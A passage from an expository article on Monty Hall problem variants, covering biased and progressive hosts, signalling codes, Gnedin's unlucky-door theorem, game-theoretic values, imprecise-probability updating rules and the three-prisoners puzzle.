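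A host might favour a number like 777,777. Suppose the contestant thinks there is a 10% chance that the host leaves this door closed whenever he can, and a 90% chance that he is a standard host. The average value of q is then about 0.1, and switching wins with probability 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Seeing the door closed also raises the probability that the host favours it from 10% to about 18%, because such a host leaves it closed about twice as often as a standard host does. The contestant should still switch, but the chance of winning is well below the 999,999 in a million it would be with a host known to be standard.

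In January 2011, John Mallinckrodt asked a physics mailing list whether people would still switch if the prize were a billion dollars, and said that he would not without solid additional information. He may have suspected a host who offers a switch only to contestants who have already picked the prize door. With a million doors, such a host could make the offer in only one game in a million, so receiving it is strong evidence that the host is not of this kind. A contestant who is unsure whether they face this host or a standard one should stay only if, before the offer, they thought this host was about a million times more likely.

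## When doors are opened one at a time, when should the contestant switch?

Suppose a car is behind one of n doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. The contestant may then keep the pick or move to any other closed door. The host continues to open goat doors one at a time, making the same offer after each, until only two doors remain closed and the contestant makes a final choice. He never opens the door the contestant currently holds, but he may open one the contestant held earlier. If more than one door is eligible, he chooses among them at random. Lucas and Rosenhouse (2009), in *Optimal strategies for the progressive Monty Hall problem*, call this kind of game "progressive".

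The best strategy is to *switch at the last minute*, which means keeping the first pick until only two doors remain closed and then switching. With n doors, this wins with probability (n − 1)/n. Switching earlier raises the chance that the contestant's current door hides the car, but lowers the chance of winning in the end.

### The update after each opening

Suppose m doors are closed and the host is about to open one. If the car is behind the current pick, he can open any of the other m − 1 doors, so he opens a particular one with probability 1/(m − 1). If the car is behind another door, he must avoid both that door and the current pick, so he opens a particular one of the rest with probability 1/(m − 2). By Bayes' rule, the contestant then multiplies the current pick's probability by 1/(m − 1) and that of every other door still closed by 1/(m − 2), and rescales the results to sum to 1.

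When m doors are closed and the host opens one, this multiplies the odds of each other closed door against the current pick by (m − 1)/(m − 2). The factor is 3/2 when m is 4 and 2 when m is 3.

With this host, opening the doors one at a time, rather than opening the same number together, changes the probabilities only if the contestant switches before the last offer.

### Four doors

Suppose the contestant picks door 1 in 144 games, and the car is behind each of the four doors in 36 of them. When the car is behind door 1, the host opens each of the other doors first in 12 games. When it is behind door 2, he opens door 3 first in 18 games and door 4 first in 18. Likewise, when it is behind door 3, he opens door 4 first in 18 games. He therefore opens door 4 first in 48 games, and the car is behind door 1 in 12 of those, door 2 in 18 and door 3 in 18. Once he has opened door 4, the probability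 that the car is behind door 1 is 1/4, and the probability is 3/8 for each of doors 2 and 3.

The contestant can now keep door 1 or move to door 2. (Moving to door 3 would be just as good.) The table shows what the host does next in the 48 games.

| Car behind | Contestant keeps door 1, host opens 2 | Contestant keeps door 1, host opens 3 | Contestant moves to door 2, host opens 1 | Contestant moves to door 2, host opens 3 |
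|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Door 2 | 0 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Door 3 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 27 | 21 |

If the contestant kept door 1, switching now wins 18 games out of 24 whichever door the host opens, or 3/4.

If the contestant moved to door 2, the best choice depends on which door the host opens next. If he opens door 1, the car is behind door 3 with probability 2/3 and door 2 with probability 1/3, so the contestant should switch to door 3. If he opens door 3, the car is behind door 1 with probability 4/7 and door 2 with probability 3/7, so the contestant should return to door 1, their original pick.

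Counting the wins in all 48 games gives the chances for the four possible strategies.

| First offer | Last offer | Games won out of 48 | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick | Stick | 12 | 2/8 |
| Switch | Stick | 18 | 3/8 |
| Switch | Switch | 30 | 5/8 |
| Stick | Switch | 36 | 6/8 |

Weisstein, in MathWorld's *Monty Hall Problem*, lists the same four chances and gives the same advice, to stick until the last choice and then switch, for any number of stages.

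The two middle figures puzzled Sweetnam (1997), who needed them for a presentation and wrote to the mathematics site Cut the Knot to ask where they came from. Bogomolny (1997), in *Re: Multi-stage Monty Hall problem*, replied with a derivation that doesn't use Bayes' rule. Someone who switches and then sticks has to miss the car with the first pick, which has probability 3/4, and then find it by choosing between two doors, so the chance is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Someone who switches both times can win in two ways:

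- The first pick was right, with probability 1/4. The first switch is then to a goat, the host opens the only other goat door, and the second switch leads back to the car.
- The first pick and the second pick were both wrong, with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The second switch then has to lead to the car.

Together these give 5/8.

At the first offer, a contestant who switches raises the chance of holding the car from 1/4 to 3/8. That would be the right move if the game ended there, as it does when the host makes only one offer. The contestant therefore needs to know whether another offer is coming. Sticking at the first offer leads to a 3/4 chance if there is another offer and 1/4 if there isn't. Switching leads to 5/8 and 3/8. Sticking is better by 1/8 in the first case and worse by 1/8 in the second, so the contestant should wait if another offer is more likely than not. (This assumes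 that the host's decision to continue has nothing to do with where the car is.)

### Why waiting is best

When only two doors remain closed, one of them hides the car, so if the contestant's current pick is right with probability a, switching wins with probability 1 − a. A contestant who plans to switch at the end should therefore hold the door least likely to hide the car until then. That door is the first pick, which has a 1/n chance of being right. Switching earlier replaces it with a door more likely to hide the car, which makes the last switch less likely to win.

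The host's rule explains why the first pick remains such a poor door. He cannot open the current pick whatever is behind it, so the fact that it is still closed is no evidence for it. Any other door might have been opened if it hid a goat but was safe if it hid the car. Each opening is therefore a kind of test for every door except the current pick, and a door that stays closed becomes likelier compared with the pick. If the contestant keeps door 1 throughout, the other door left at the end has come through every test and door 1 has come through none. The odds in favour of the other door are the product of the factors from all the openings:

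(n − 1)/(n − 2) × (n − 2)/(n − 3) × … × 3/2 × 2/1 = n − 1

Everything cancels except the first numerator. Odds of n − 1 to 1 are a probability of (n − 1)/n.

After an early switch, the host can no longer open the new pick but can open the old one, so the old pick becomes more likely relative to the new one if it stays closed. In the four-door game, the first opening favoured door 2 over door 1 by 3 to 2. If the contestant then moved to door 2 and the host opened door 3, the second opening favoured door 1 over door 2 by 2 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 3 in favour of door 1, which is the 4/7 in the count. If the host opened door 1 instead, door 3 is ahead of door 2 by 2 to 1, because the first opening favoured neither over the other. Had the contestant kept door 1 until the end, the odds in favour of switching would have been 3/2 × 2, or 3 to 1.

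The same product shows that no strategy can beat waiting with this host. An opening changes the odds between the last two closed doors only if one of them was the current pick at the time, and then it favours the other by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 2). The odds are most uneven, at n − 1 to 1, when the same one of the two was the current pick at every opening. Neither door can therefore have a probability above (n − 1)/n of hiding the car, so no final choice can win more often than that. The contestant can reach this limit in every game only by keeping the first pick until the last offer and then switching.

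In 1992, V. V. Bapeswara Rao and M. Bhaskara Rao proposed last-minute switching as the best strategy for this game. Gnedin (2018), in *The Unlucky Door*, credits Rosenhouse's book with the result that the maximum probability of winning with four doors is 3/4 when the host chooses at random. In a review of the book, Barbeau corrects an inequality in its chapter on many doors to give the upper limit derived above, (n − 1)/n.

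Lucas, Rosenhouse and Schepler (2009), in *The Monty Hall Problem, Reconsidered*, make the host's random choice of door a rule of the classic game. Last-minute switching wins (n − 1)/n of all games even without this rule, but the rule is needed to show that no other strategy wins more often.

### What early switches cost

Bogomolny suggested that Sweetnam try five doors next. The contestant then gets three offers to switch, so there are eight strategies. In this table, a contestant who switches moves to one of the other closed doors at random.

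| First offer | Second offer | Last offer | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick | Stick | Switch | 24/30 |
| Switch | Stick | Switch | 22/30 |
| Switch | Switch | Switch | 19/30 |
| Stick | Switch | Switch | 18/30 |
| Stick | Switch | Stick | 12/30 |
| Switch | Switch | Stick | 11/30 |
| Switch | Stick | Stick | 8/30 |
| Stick | Stick | Stick | 6/30 |

The four strategies that end with a switch are all better than the four that don't. Compared with switching only at the last offer, switching at the first and last lowers the chance of winning by only 2/30, but switching at the second and last lowers it by 6/30.

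The cost depends on how many doors are closed at the time. Suppose the contestant makes one early switch when k doors are closed, keeps the new door until the last offer, and then switches again. The k − 1 doors other than the first pick share a probability of (n − 1)/n, so the new pick is right with probability (n − 1)/(n(k − 1)), and the final switch wins with probability:

1 − (n − 1)/(n(k − 1))

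With 100 doors, a contestant who switches only at the last offer wins with probability 0.99. Also switching at the first offer, when 99 doors are closed, reduces this only to 0.9899, because the new door is almost as unlikely to hide the car as the old one. If the extra switch comes when ten doors are closed, the probability falls to 0.89. If it comes when three are closed, one offer before the last, the probability falls to 0.505, which is barely better than choosing randomly between the final two doors.

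### Switching at every offer

A contestant who has learned from the three-door game that switching is right might switch at every offer. Let aₘ be the chance that the current pick hides the car when m doors are closed. At the start this is 1/n. After the next opening, the other m − 2 closed doors share the remaining probability of 1 − aₘ. A move to one of them at random gives:

aₘ₋₁ = (1 − aₘ)/(m − 2)

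If the contestant switches every time the host opens a door, the chance of holding the car with five doors rises from 1/5 to (4/5)/3 = 4/15, then to (11/15)/2 = 11/30, and finally to 19/30. This is well below the 24/30 chance from waiting to switch until only two doors remain closed.

To find what happens with many doors, apply the recurrence backwards from the end:

a₂ = 1 − a₃ = 1 − 1/2 + a₄/2 = 1 − 1/2 + 1/6 − a₅/6 = …

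The denominators are factorials, so the sum is 1 − 1/2! + 1/3! − 1/4! + …, with a last term of size aₙ/(n − 2)!. As n grows, this last term shrinks towards zero and the sum approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The chance of winning is 0.667 with three doors, 0.625 with four, 0.633 with five and 0.632 with six, and it hardly changes after that. With a million doors, someone who switches at every offer loses about 37% of games, whereas someone who switches only at the last offer loses one in a million.

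These figures assume that the contestant chooses at random among the other closed doors, ignoring which ones they held before. Remembering those doors helps a little. With five doors, suppose the contestant has moved from door 1 to door 2 and must move again. If door 1 is still closed, it is less likely to hide the car than a door the contestant has never held, so it is the better one to hold before the last switch. Going back to door 1 at the second offer whenever possible raises the overall chance of winning from 19/30 to 20/30.

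### A host who spares every door the contestant has held

Waiting is best partly because the host is allowed to open a door that the contestant has given up. Depuydt and Gill calculated what happens if he isn't. The contestant picks door 1 of six, and the host opens two others, say doors 5 and 6, to reveal goats. Door 1 still has a 1/6 chance, or 3/18, of hiding the car, and doors 2, 3 and 4 have 5/18 each. The contestant switches to door 2, and the host then opens door 4. The probabilities are now 3/18 for door 1, 5/18 for door 2 and 10/18 for door 3.

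These figures are right only if the host was not allowed to open door 1 or door 2. That left him doors 3 and 4. If the car was behind door 1 or door 2, he opened door 4 with probability 1/2. If it was behind door 3, he had to open door 4. Opening door 4 therefore doubles the odds of door 3 relative to each of the other two closed doors.

With such a host, moving early is better than waiting. If the contestant keeps door 1 through both rounds, two other doors remain closed, each with a 5/12 chance (about 0.42) of hiding the car. Moving to door 2 and then to door 3 wins with probability 10/18, or about 0.56. Holding two doors in turn forces the host to leave both closed, so he has fewer doors to choose from when avoiding the car.

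If the host could have opened door 1 but opened door 4 instead, the probabilities for doors 1, 2 and 3 are 9/34, 10/34 and 15/34. Across everything this host might do in the second round, switching early and then taking the likeliest door wins 5/12 of games on average, the same as waiting. Switching early does no harm here because the game stops with three doors closed, but it lowers the chance of winning in a game that continues until only two are closed.

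A host who never opens a door the contestant has picked can run out of doors to open. In the four-door game, suppose the contestant picks door 1, the host opens door 4, and the contestant switches to door 2. If the car is behind door 3, the host has no door left to open, because the contestant has picked doors 1 and 2 and door 3 hides the car.

Depuydt and Gill also ask what follows if somebody opens the original pick in the six-door game and finds a goat. Allowing for the chance that the car was there, they conclude that the three other closed doors then have a probability of 1/3 each. This is correct if whoever opened the door did so without regard to where the car was. But if a host had to show a goat and could have opened any door except the current pick, door 2, then door 2 has a probability of only 1/4 because he could not have opened it, and the other two have 3/8 each.

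### A random host

If the host chooses at random from the doors other than the contestant's current pick, the timing of a switch makes no difference. After he reveals each goat, the doors still closed are equally likely to hide the car, no matter how many times the contestant has switched. The same is true when he opens several doors at once.

In 144 games with four doors, the random host exposes the car at the first opening in 36 games and at the second in another 36. The contestant wins 36 of the 72 games that reach the last offer, whatever strategy they follow. With n doors, the game reaches the last offer with probability 2/n, and every strategy wins 1/n of all games, which is the chance of picking the car at the start.

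### A host who signals

A biased host can give away the car's position without meaning to. Suppose there are four doors, the contestant keeps door 1, and the host always opens the lowest-numbered door he is allowed to. If the car is behind door 2, he opens doors 3 and 4. If it is behind door 3, he opens 2 and 4. If it is behind door 1 or door 4, he opens 2 and then 3. A contestant who knows the host's habit can tell where the car is in the first two cases, but in the last case doors 1 and 4 are equally likely. The overall chance of winning by switching is still 3/4.

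A host who wants the contestant to win can remove that last uncertainty. Gnedin describes a code that the two of them could agree on before the show. The contestant keeps the first pick until both openings are over, and the order of the openings then reveals where the car is. For a first pick of door 1, the code is:

| Car behind | Host opens first | Host opens second | Contestant's final choice |
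|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | Door 3 | Stay with door 1 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | Door 4 | Switch to door 2 |
| Door 3 | Door 4 | Door 2 | Switch to door 3 |
| Door 4 | Door 3 | Door 2 | Switch to door 4 |

The table is easier to remember with the four doors pictured in a circle. If the contestant picks door 1 and the car is behind door 1, 2 or 3, the host starts from the car and goes clockwise, opening the next two doors he is allowed to open. When the car is behind door 3, he opens door 4, skips door 1 because the contestant holds it, and opens door 2. If the car is behind door 4, he goes anticlockwise and opens door 3 and then door 2. For any other first pick, the numbers rotate. If the contestant picks door 2, every number in the table goes up by one, with 4 becoming 1, so when the car is behind door 3, the host opens door 4 and then door 1.

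Every row has a different sequence, so a contestant who knows the code wins every game. In the first and last rows, the host opens doors 2 and 3, and only the order distinguishes a car behind door 1 from one behind door 4. If he opened the two doors together, he would have only three possible signals (doors 2 and 3, 2 and 4, or 3 and 4) for four possible positions of the car. At least two positions would share a signal, and the contestant could not win in both. Gnedin proves that, for any number of doors, no strategy wins every game when the host opens all but two at once, because every strategy has an "unlucky door" that the contestant never ends up with.

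A simpler code would also work. When two doors are left, the contestant knows that the car is behind one of them and needs to learn only whether to stay or switch. The host could open the doors in ascending order to mean "switch" and in descending order to mean "stay". This works with four or more doors. With three, he opens only one door, so there is no order to use.

Under Gnedin's code, the pair need no communication during the show beyond the door openings, and the code works however the producers place the car. They can also agree to change the code from round to round. Gnedin notes that a contestant who hasn't been told the code might work it out from watching enough earlier games. A contestant who knows nothing about the code can switch only at the last opportunity, which wins three games in four if the car is equally likely to be behind each of the four doors.

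## What should a contestant do who does not know the host's rule?

If the host must always show a goat and offer a switch, a contestant who doesn't know the host's rule can pick a door at random and then switch, which wins two games in three whatever the rule is. If the host may withhold the offer, the same plan can lose every game, and the only safe course is to refuse any offer to switch.

### A host who may withhold the offer

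Suppose the host opens a goat door and offers a switch with probability a in a match, and with probability b when the first pick is wrong. In the remaining games he makes no offer, and the contestant gets whatever is behind the first pick. By Bayes' rule, once he has made an offer, the first pick is right with probability:

P(match | offer) = (1/3 × a) ÷ (1/3 × a + 2/3 × b) = a ÷ (a + 2b)

Switching wins with the remaining probability, 2b/(a + 2b), so it is the better choice when a is less than 2b. (The formula assumes that in a match he chooses evenly between the two goats. If he opens the door he did with probability q in a match, the odds in favour of switching are b to aq.)

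The table shows 300 games with each of four hosts, with the car behind the first pick in 100 of them.

| Host | a | b | Offers in a match | Offers after a wrong pick | Switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard host | 1 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 2/3 of offers |
| Offers only in a match | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | never |
| Offers only after a wrong pick | 0 | 1 | 0 | 200 | always |
| Always offers in a match, otherwise tosses a coin | 1 | 1/2 | 100 | 100 | 1/2 of offers |

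When Hall beat Tierney at the dining table, he offered a switch only if the first pick was right. A contestant who accepts this host's offers loses every game, because he gets no chance to switch after a wrong pick and switches away from the prize after a right one. A contestant who refuses still wins a third of games. If the host instead offers a switch only after a wrong pick, a contestant who knows the rule can win every game by accepting every offer, since no offer means the first pick is right.

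Switching makes no difference with the coin-tossing host, because his likelihoods are the same as the random host's. In the other 100 games, the random host exposes the car, while the coin-tossing host leaves the contestant with a goat.

A contestant who doesn't know a and b can put their average values into the formula. Suppose the contestant thinks the host is standard with probability r and otherwise offers a switch only in a match. Then a averages 1 and b averages r, so switching wins with probability 2r/(1 + 2r). This is above 1/2 only if r is above 1/2.

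The offer to switch is evidence that the host is standard, because a standard host makes it in every game and a hostile host makes it in a third of games. If r is 1/2, the offer raises the probability of a standard host to 3/4, and switching wins with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. If the contestant has also seen this host make an offer to one other contestant in an earlier show, r rises from 1/2 to 3/4 before the game begins, and switching wins with probability 0.6. After two such shows, r is 9/10 and the probability is about 0.64.

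Suspecting a trick is not always a reason to stay, because the host might also be trying to help. If the contestant gives probability s to a host who offers a switch only after a correct pick, the same probability to a host who offers it only after a wrong pick, and the rest to the standard host, who always offers it, then the chance of an offer is 1 − s whether the first pick was right or wrong. Switching therefore wins with probability 2/3, as in the ordinary game.

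### The unlucky door

Suppose the host must open a goat door and offer a switch, but the contestant doesn't know which goat he prefers to show, or even how the crew placed the car. One argument for switching uses no probabilities and instead compares complete plans made before the show. A plan specifies the first pick and, for each of the other two doors, whether the contestant will switch to that door if the host offers it. With three first picks and two possible responses to each of two offers, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 plans.

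Gnedin proves that for every plan there is at least one door such that, if the car is behind it, the contestant never finds it, whatever the host prefers. He calls this the unlucky-door theorem. The proof has two cases.

- **The plan always switches.** The contestant never ends up with the first pick, so the first pick is the unlucky door.
- **The plan sometimes stays.** Say the contestant picks door 1 and would stay if the host offered door 2. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3 and offer door 2. The contestant stays with door 1 and loses, so door 2 is unlucky.

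A contestant who picks the unlucky door first and always switches wins whenever the car is behind another door. This plan therefore wins whenever the original plan does, and perhaps in other cases too. Decision theorists say that it *weakly dominates* the original.

*The Monty Hall Problem in the Game Theory Class* (Gnedin, 2011) tabulates the results of all twelve plans. The table below shows the four that begin with door 1 and the two that begin with another door and always switch. When the car is behind door 1, the result of a plan that begins there can depend on which door the host chooses to offer, so that case has two columns.

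| Plan | Car behind 1, host prefers to offer 2 | Car behind 1, host prefers to offer 3 | Car behind 2 | Car behind 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick 1, always stay | Win | Win | Lose | Lose |
| Pick 1, stay if offered 2, switch if offered 3 | Win | Lose | Lose | Win |
| Pick 1, switch if offered 2, stay if offered 3 | Lose | Win | Win | Lose |
| Pick 1, always switch | Lose | Lose | Win | Win |
| Pick 2, always switch | Win | Win | Lose | Win |
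| Pick 3, always switch | Win | Win | Win | Lose |

Each of the three plans that sometimes stay has a rival in the last two rows that wins in every column where that plan wins, and in at least one more. The second plan in the table stays if the host offers door 2, so its rival is to pick door 2 and always switch. The rival also wins when the car is behind door 1 and the original plan loses by switching to door 3. Gnedin finds it amazing that staying is what makes the plan inferior.

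*Dominance in the Monty Hall Problem* (Gnedin, 2011) extends the proof to any number of doors, provided the host opens all but one of the unpicked doors at once. The proof fails when he opens them one at a time, because the order can then signal where the car is.

The theorem is less help to a contestant who has already picked door 1 and seen door 3 opened, and so can no longer start with door 2. Staying wins if the car is behind door 1 and switching wins if it is behind door 2, so neither choice dominates the other. Gnedin's reply to the question in *Parade* is that you should switch because, if you planned to stay with door 1 when offered door 2, somebody else could have beaten your plan by picking door 2 and switching. That is a good criticism of the plan, but it doesn't show that switching is now the better move. To establish that, the contestant needs some information about where the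 car is likely to be. Equal priors are enough, since switching then wins with probability 1/(1 + q), which is never below 1/2.

Gill notes that the contestant makes two decisions but the question mentions only the second. He would rather the question had begun, "Suppose you're going to be on a game show tonight", so that the reader could still choose the first door.

### Starting with the least likely door

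The theorem also gives the best plan when the car is more likely to be behind some doors than others. Every plan loses when the car is behind its unlucky door, so no plan can win with a probability higher than 1 minus the prior probability of the least likely door. Picking that door and always switching achieves this maximum, which is why Gnedin advises contestants to begin by trying to miss the car.

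In the earlier example with priors of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, that meant picking door 3 and winning with probability 7/9. The contestant needed to know only which door was least likely. A contestant who starts with door 1 can do no better, and may do worse, even when knowing exactly how often the host opens door 3 in a match and making the better choice after every opening. This contestant wins with probability 7/9 if the host always opens door 2 in a match, 6/9 if he always opens door 3, and 5/9 if he tosses a coin.

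### The show as a game between two opponents

In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is the other's loss. The show is zero-sum if the host and his crew want to keep the car as much as the contestant wants to win it, and can hide it wherever they like. The *value* of the game is the highest chance of winning that the contestant can guarantee against any host. It is also the lowest chance the host can hold any contestant to. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that these two chances are equal in every finite zero-sum game if both sides may choose at random.

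If the host must open a goat door and offer a switch, the value is 2/3. Both guarantees are easy to check.

- **The contestant's guarantee.** The contestant rolls a die to choose the first door and then always switches. Wherever the car is, the first pick misses it with probability 2/3, and switching then wins.
- **The host's guarantee.** The crew hides the car at random. Whatever the contestant's plan, the car is behind its unlucky door with probability at least 1/3, so the contestant wins with probability at most 2/3.

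Gill calls the contestant's strategy "symmetrize and switch". The contestant uses a die to choose the first door because the crew might know the contestant's habits. Someone who always starts with door 1 and switches will lose every game if the crew always puts the car behind it.

Gill's solution has the host toss a coin when he can show either goat, but Gnedin shows that any preference serves the host equally well, so long as the crew hides the car at random. For the contestant, only the strategy in Gill's solution guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. Gnedin removes every plan that another plan dominates, which leaves a simple game in which each side names a door and the contestant wins if the doors are different. The contestant's first pick is therefore in effect a guess at a door that hides a goat.

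If the host may decline to open a door, the value of the game falls to 1/3. He can hold the contestant to that chance by hiding the car at random and never offering a switch. The contestant can guarantee the same 1/3 by choosing the first door at random and refusing every offer. Any willingness to switch weakens this guarantee, because the host could make offers only when the first door hides the car. A host who always offers a switch in that case, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to offer one, also holds the contestant to 1/3.

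The cautious strategy is therefore to always switch if the host must offer the switch, and never to switch if he can choose whether to offer it. A contestant who doesn't know whether the host has that choice can't tell which strategy applies. Refusing to switch wins a third of games whatever the host does, while accepting every offer can win anywhere from none to all of them.

Planning for the worst makes most sense if the host is an opponent, but Gnedin also considers a host who wants the contestant to win and one who doesn't care. A friendly host who hides the car himself could agree with the contestant to put it behind door 1 every time, and the contestant would then pick door 1 and stay. If a crew hides the car at random, even a friendly host who has to open a door cannot raise the contestant's chance above 2/3, because of the unlucky door. A friendly host who may withhold the offer to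 switch can raise the chance to certainty by making the offer only after a wrong pick. Gnedin advises anyone who doubts the host's intentions to keep switching, but he gives this advice for a game in which the host must make the offer.

### When the answer is a range

Gill thinks nearly everyone will agree that a contestant who picks a door at random and then switches has a 2/3 chance of winning. Once the host has opened a particular door, people who treat probability as personal uncertainty will still answer 2/3, while those who treat it as a long-run frequency will say they don't know the chance. Gill thinks this disagreement doesn't matter, since the contestant should switch on either view.

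A contestant who doesn't know the host's preference can also give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose the car is equally likely to be behind each door and the contestant picks door 1. As before, q stands for the host's chance of opening door 3 in a match. The contestant allows q to be anything from 0 to 1 and makes no claim about which values are likelier. Before the host opens a door, the first pick has a 1/3 probability of being right, whatever q is. Afterwards, that probability depends on q and on which door the host opened.

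| q | First pick right, after door 3 opens | First pick right, after door 2 opens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1/5 | 3/7 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | 3/7 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Whichever door the host opens, the probability that the contestant's first choice is right changes from exactly 1/3 to a range from 0 to 1/2. Statisticians use the term *dilation* when the range of a probability widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. Dilation cannot happen with a single value of q, because the two results in each row of the table have to average out to the original 1/3. Both columns run from 0 to 1/2 only because they reach each extreme at opposite values of q.

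Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, derive the same range for an equivalent puzzle about prisoners and compare three rules for updating a set of probabilities. The rules differ in how they treat two quantities. The probability that the host opens door 3 and the first pick is right is q/3, which lies between 0 and 1/3. The probability that he opens door 3 at all is (1 + q)/3, which lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

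- **The generalised Bayes rule** applies Bayes' rule separately for every value of q and reports the lowest and highest results, 0 and 1/2.
- **Dempster's rule** divides the highest value of one quantity by the highest value of the other. This gives (1/3) ÷ (2/3), or exactly 1/2.
- **The Geometric rule** divides the lowest by the lowest. This gives 0 ÷ (1/3), or exactly 0.

By symmetry, each rule gives the same answer whether the host opens door 2 or door 3, so Dempster's rule gives the popular answer of 1/2 either way. That answer assumes that in a match the host always opens door 3, if he has opened door 3, or always opens door 2, if he has opened door 2. These two assumptions contradict each other, as do the opposite assumptions behind the Geometric rule.

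Contradictions like this can cost money. Before a door opens, a contestant who uses Dempster's rule thinks about 67 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first pick is wrong. After either door opens, the contestant thinks 50 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first pick is right. Buying both tickets costs about $1.17, and exactly one pays, so the contestant is certain to lose about 17 cents. Gong and Meng call this *sure loss* and note that the generalised Bayes rule never leads to it, although that rule is the most prone to dilation.

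They also find that the choice of rule doesn't affect the decision to switch. Even under the generalised Bayes rule, which gives the widest range, the first pick's chance is at most 1/2 and the offered door's is at least 1/2. Knowing a little about the host strengthens the case for switching. For example, if the contestant knows that q is between 1/4 and 3/4, the first pick's chance is at most 3/7 whichever door the host opens.

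Always switching wins with an overall probability of 2/3, however the host chooses between two goats. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) confirm this in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* with a small programming language. Its programs can contain ordinary coin tosses, with a stated probability of heads, and "Knightian" ones, whose probability of heads may be anything from 0 to 1. In their Monty Hall program, ordinary tosses place the car, and a Knightian toss decides which goat the host shows when the contestant's first pick is the car. To find the range of an outcome's probability, the software sets each Knightian toss first to certain tails and then to certain heads, does an ordinary calculation for each setting, and reports the lowest and highest results, which are both 2/3 for always switching.

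This program calculates the chance of winning over all games, not just those in which door 3 opens. If it used the language's command for conditioning on an observation to keep only those games, switching would win with probability 1 at one setting and 1/2 at the other.

Unlike uncertainty about which goat the host prefers, uncertainty about when he offers a switch affects the contestant's overall chance of winning. If a and b are both Knightian, a contestant who accepts every offer has an overall chance of (1 − a + 2b)/3, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

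### Can a contestant act on a range?

Dilation is a problem for anyone who judges an action by its worst case. Suppose the car is worth $30,000 and the contestant cannot switch, as Hall said was true on his show. After revealing a goat, the host offers $5,000 for the contestant's door. Before the show, the contestant can work out that refusing is worth $10,000 on average for every value of q, so the better plan is to refuse. Once the host opens door 3, the first pick's chance may be as low as 0. Refusing could then be worth nothing, so a contestant who follows the worst-case rule takes the money. The same is true if the host opens door 2. The contestant therefore knows in advance that they will abandon their plan whichever door the host opens, at an average cost of $5,000.

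Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, call this *time inconsistency*. They explain the two recommendations as correct answers to different games, in which an imagined opponent chooses the true probabilities from the set at different times. If the opponent has to choose before the observation, the contestant's best protection is the original plan, but if he can wait until afterwards, it is the choice with the best worst case given what the contestant has seen.

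For the game show, the plan seems the better guide. An opponent who waited until a door opened to set q could choose 0 after door 3 and 1 after door 2, so that the first pick was always wrong. A host with a fixed q cannot do this, because a q of 0 gives the first pick an even chance when door 2 opens. The first pick is right in a third of all games, so an opponent could make it always wrong only by moving the car. Grünwald and Halpern say that most people who use the worst-case rule do not face an opponent and just have no idea which probabilities are correct.

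They use the Monty Hall problem as an example in which updating on the open door and then applying the worst-case rule leads to the wrong choice. In their account, a contestant who does this will toss a fair coin to choose between the two closed doors, whereas the best plan in advance is always to switch. This overstates the conflict, because the worst-case rule also allows the contestant to switch. After the host opens door 3, the coin toss wins with probability 1/2 for every q. Switching wins with probability 1/2 when q is 1 and more often for any other q. Both therefore have a worst case of 1/2, and the rule does not rank one above the other.

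Grünwald and Halpern describe a different way of comparing actions, from the statistician Peter Walley, that does support switching. Under this ordering, one action is at least as good as another if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. Switching passes this test against both staying and tossing a coin. But the test often can't rank two actions. In the cash example, once door 3 has opened, refusing is worth more than $5,000 for some values of q and less for others, so the test ranks neither choice above the other.

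There is also disagreement about how to interpret dilation. According to *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021), cases like this make the earlier probability seem too precise, the later range too imprecise, or both. Here the car is equally likely to be behind each door, so the earlier 1/3 is hard to fault and any mistake must lie in the later range. The paper's remedy is to add further levels of confidence about the probabilities. The simplest version puts weights on the possible values of q. Any weights that give q an average of 1/2 return the first pick's chance to exactly 1/3, but a contestant who gives a range has already declined to choose weights.

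Gong and Meng instead blame the missing protocol. Each of the three updating rules replaces it with its own assumptions about how the evidence arose, and Gong and Meng advise users to check that these assumptions suit the case before relying on the result. The contestant can decide to switch without resolving this dispute, but must resolve it to judge a cash offer between $0 and $15,000 for the first pick.

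## Which other puzzles turn on how a statement or glimpse came about?

Puzzles about prisoners, coins, children and playing cards can be solved like the Monty Hall problem, by asking how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis. In each, somebody learns a fact that rules out a possibility, and the tempting mistake is to keep the relative probabilities of the remaining possibilities unchanged. Two people who learn the same fact in different ways can both be right to draw different conclusions from it.

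### The three prisoners

In the puzzle that Gardner published in *Probability and Ambiguity* (1959), three men, A, B and C, are sentenced to death. The governor draws one name from a hat, pardons that man and tells only the warden. A asks the warden to name one of the other two who will die, and to choose by coin toss if both will. The warden names B. A concludes that his chance of living has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, since only he and C are left. He tells C what happened, and C concludes the same about himself.

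In fact A's chance is still 1/3, and C's is now 2/3. Each part of the story matches a part of the game show.

| Game show | Prison |
|---|---|
| Car | Pardon |
| Contestant's first pick | A, who asks the question |
| Host | Warden |
| Door opened to show a goat | B, whom the warden names |
| Door offered in exchange | C |
| Random choice between two goats | Coin toss if the pardon is A's |

The warden names B with probability 1/2 if A is to be pardoned, 0 if B is, and 1 if C is. The standard host opens door 3 with the same probabilities in the corresponding cases.

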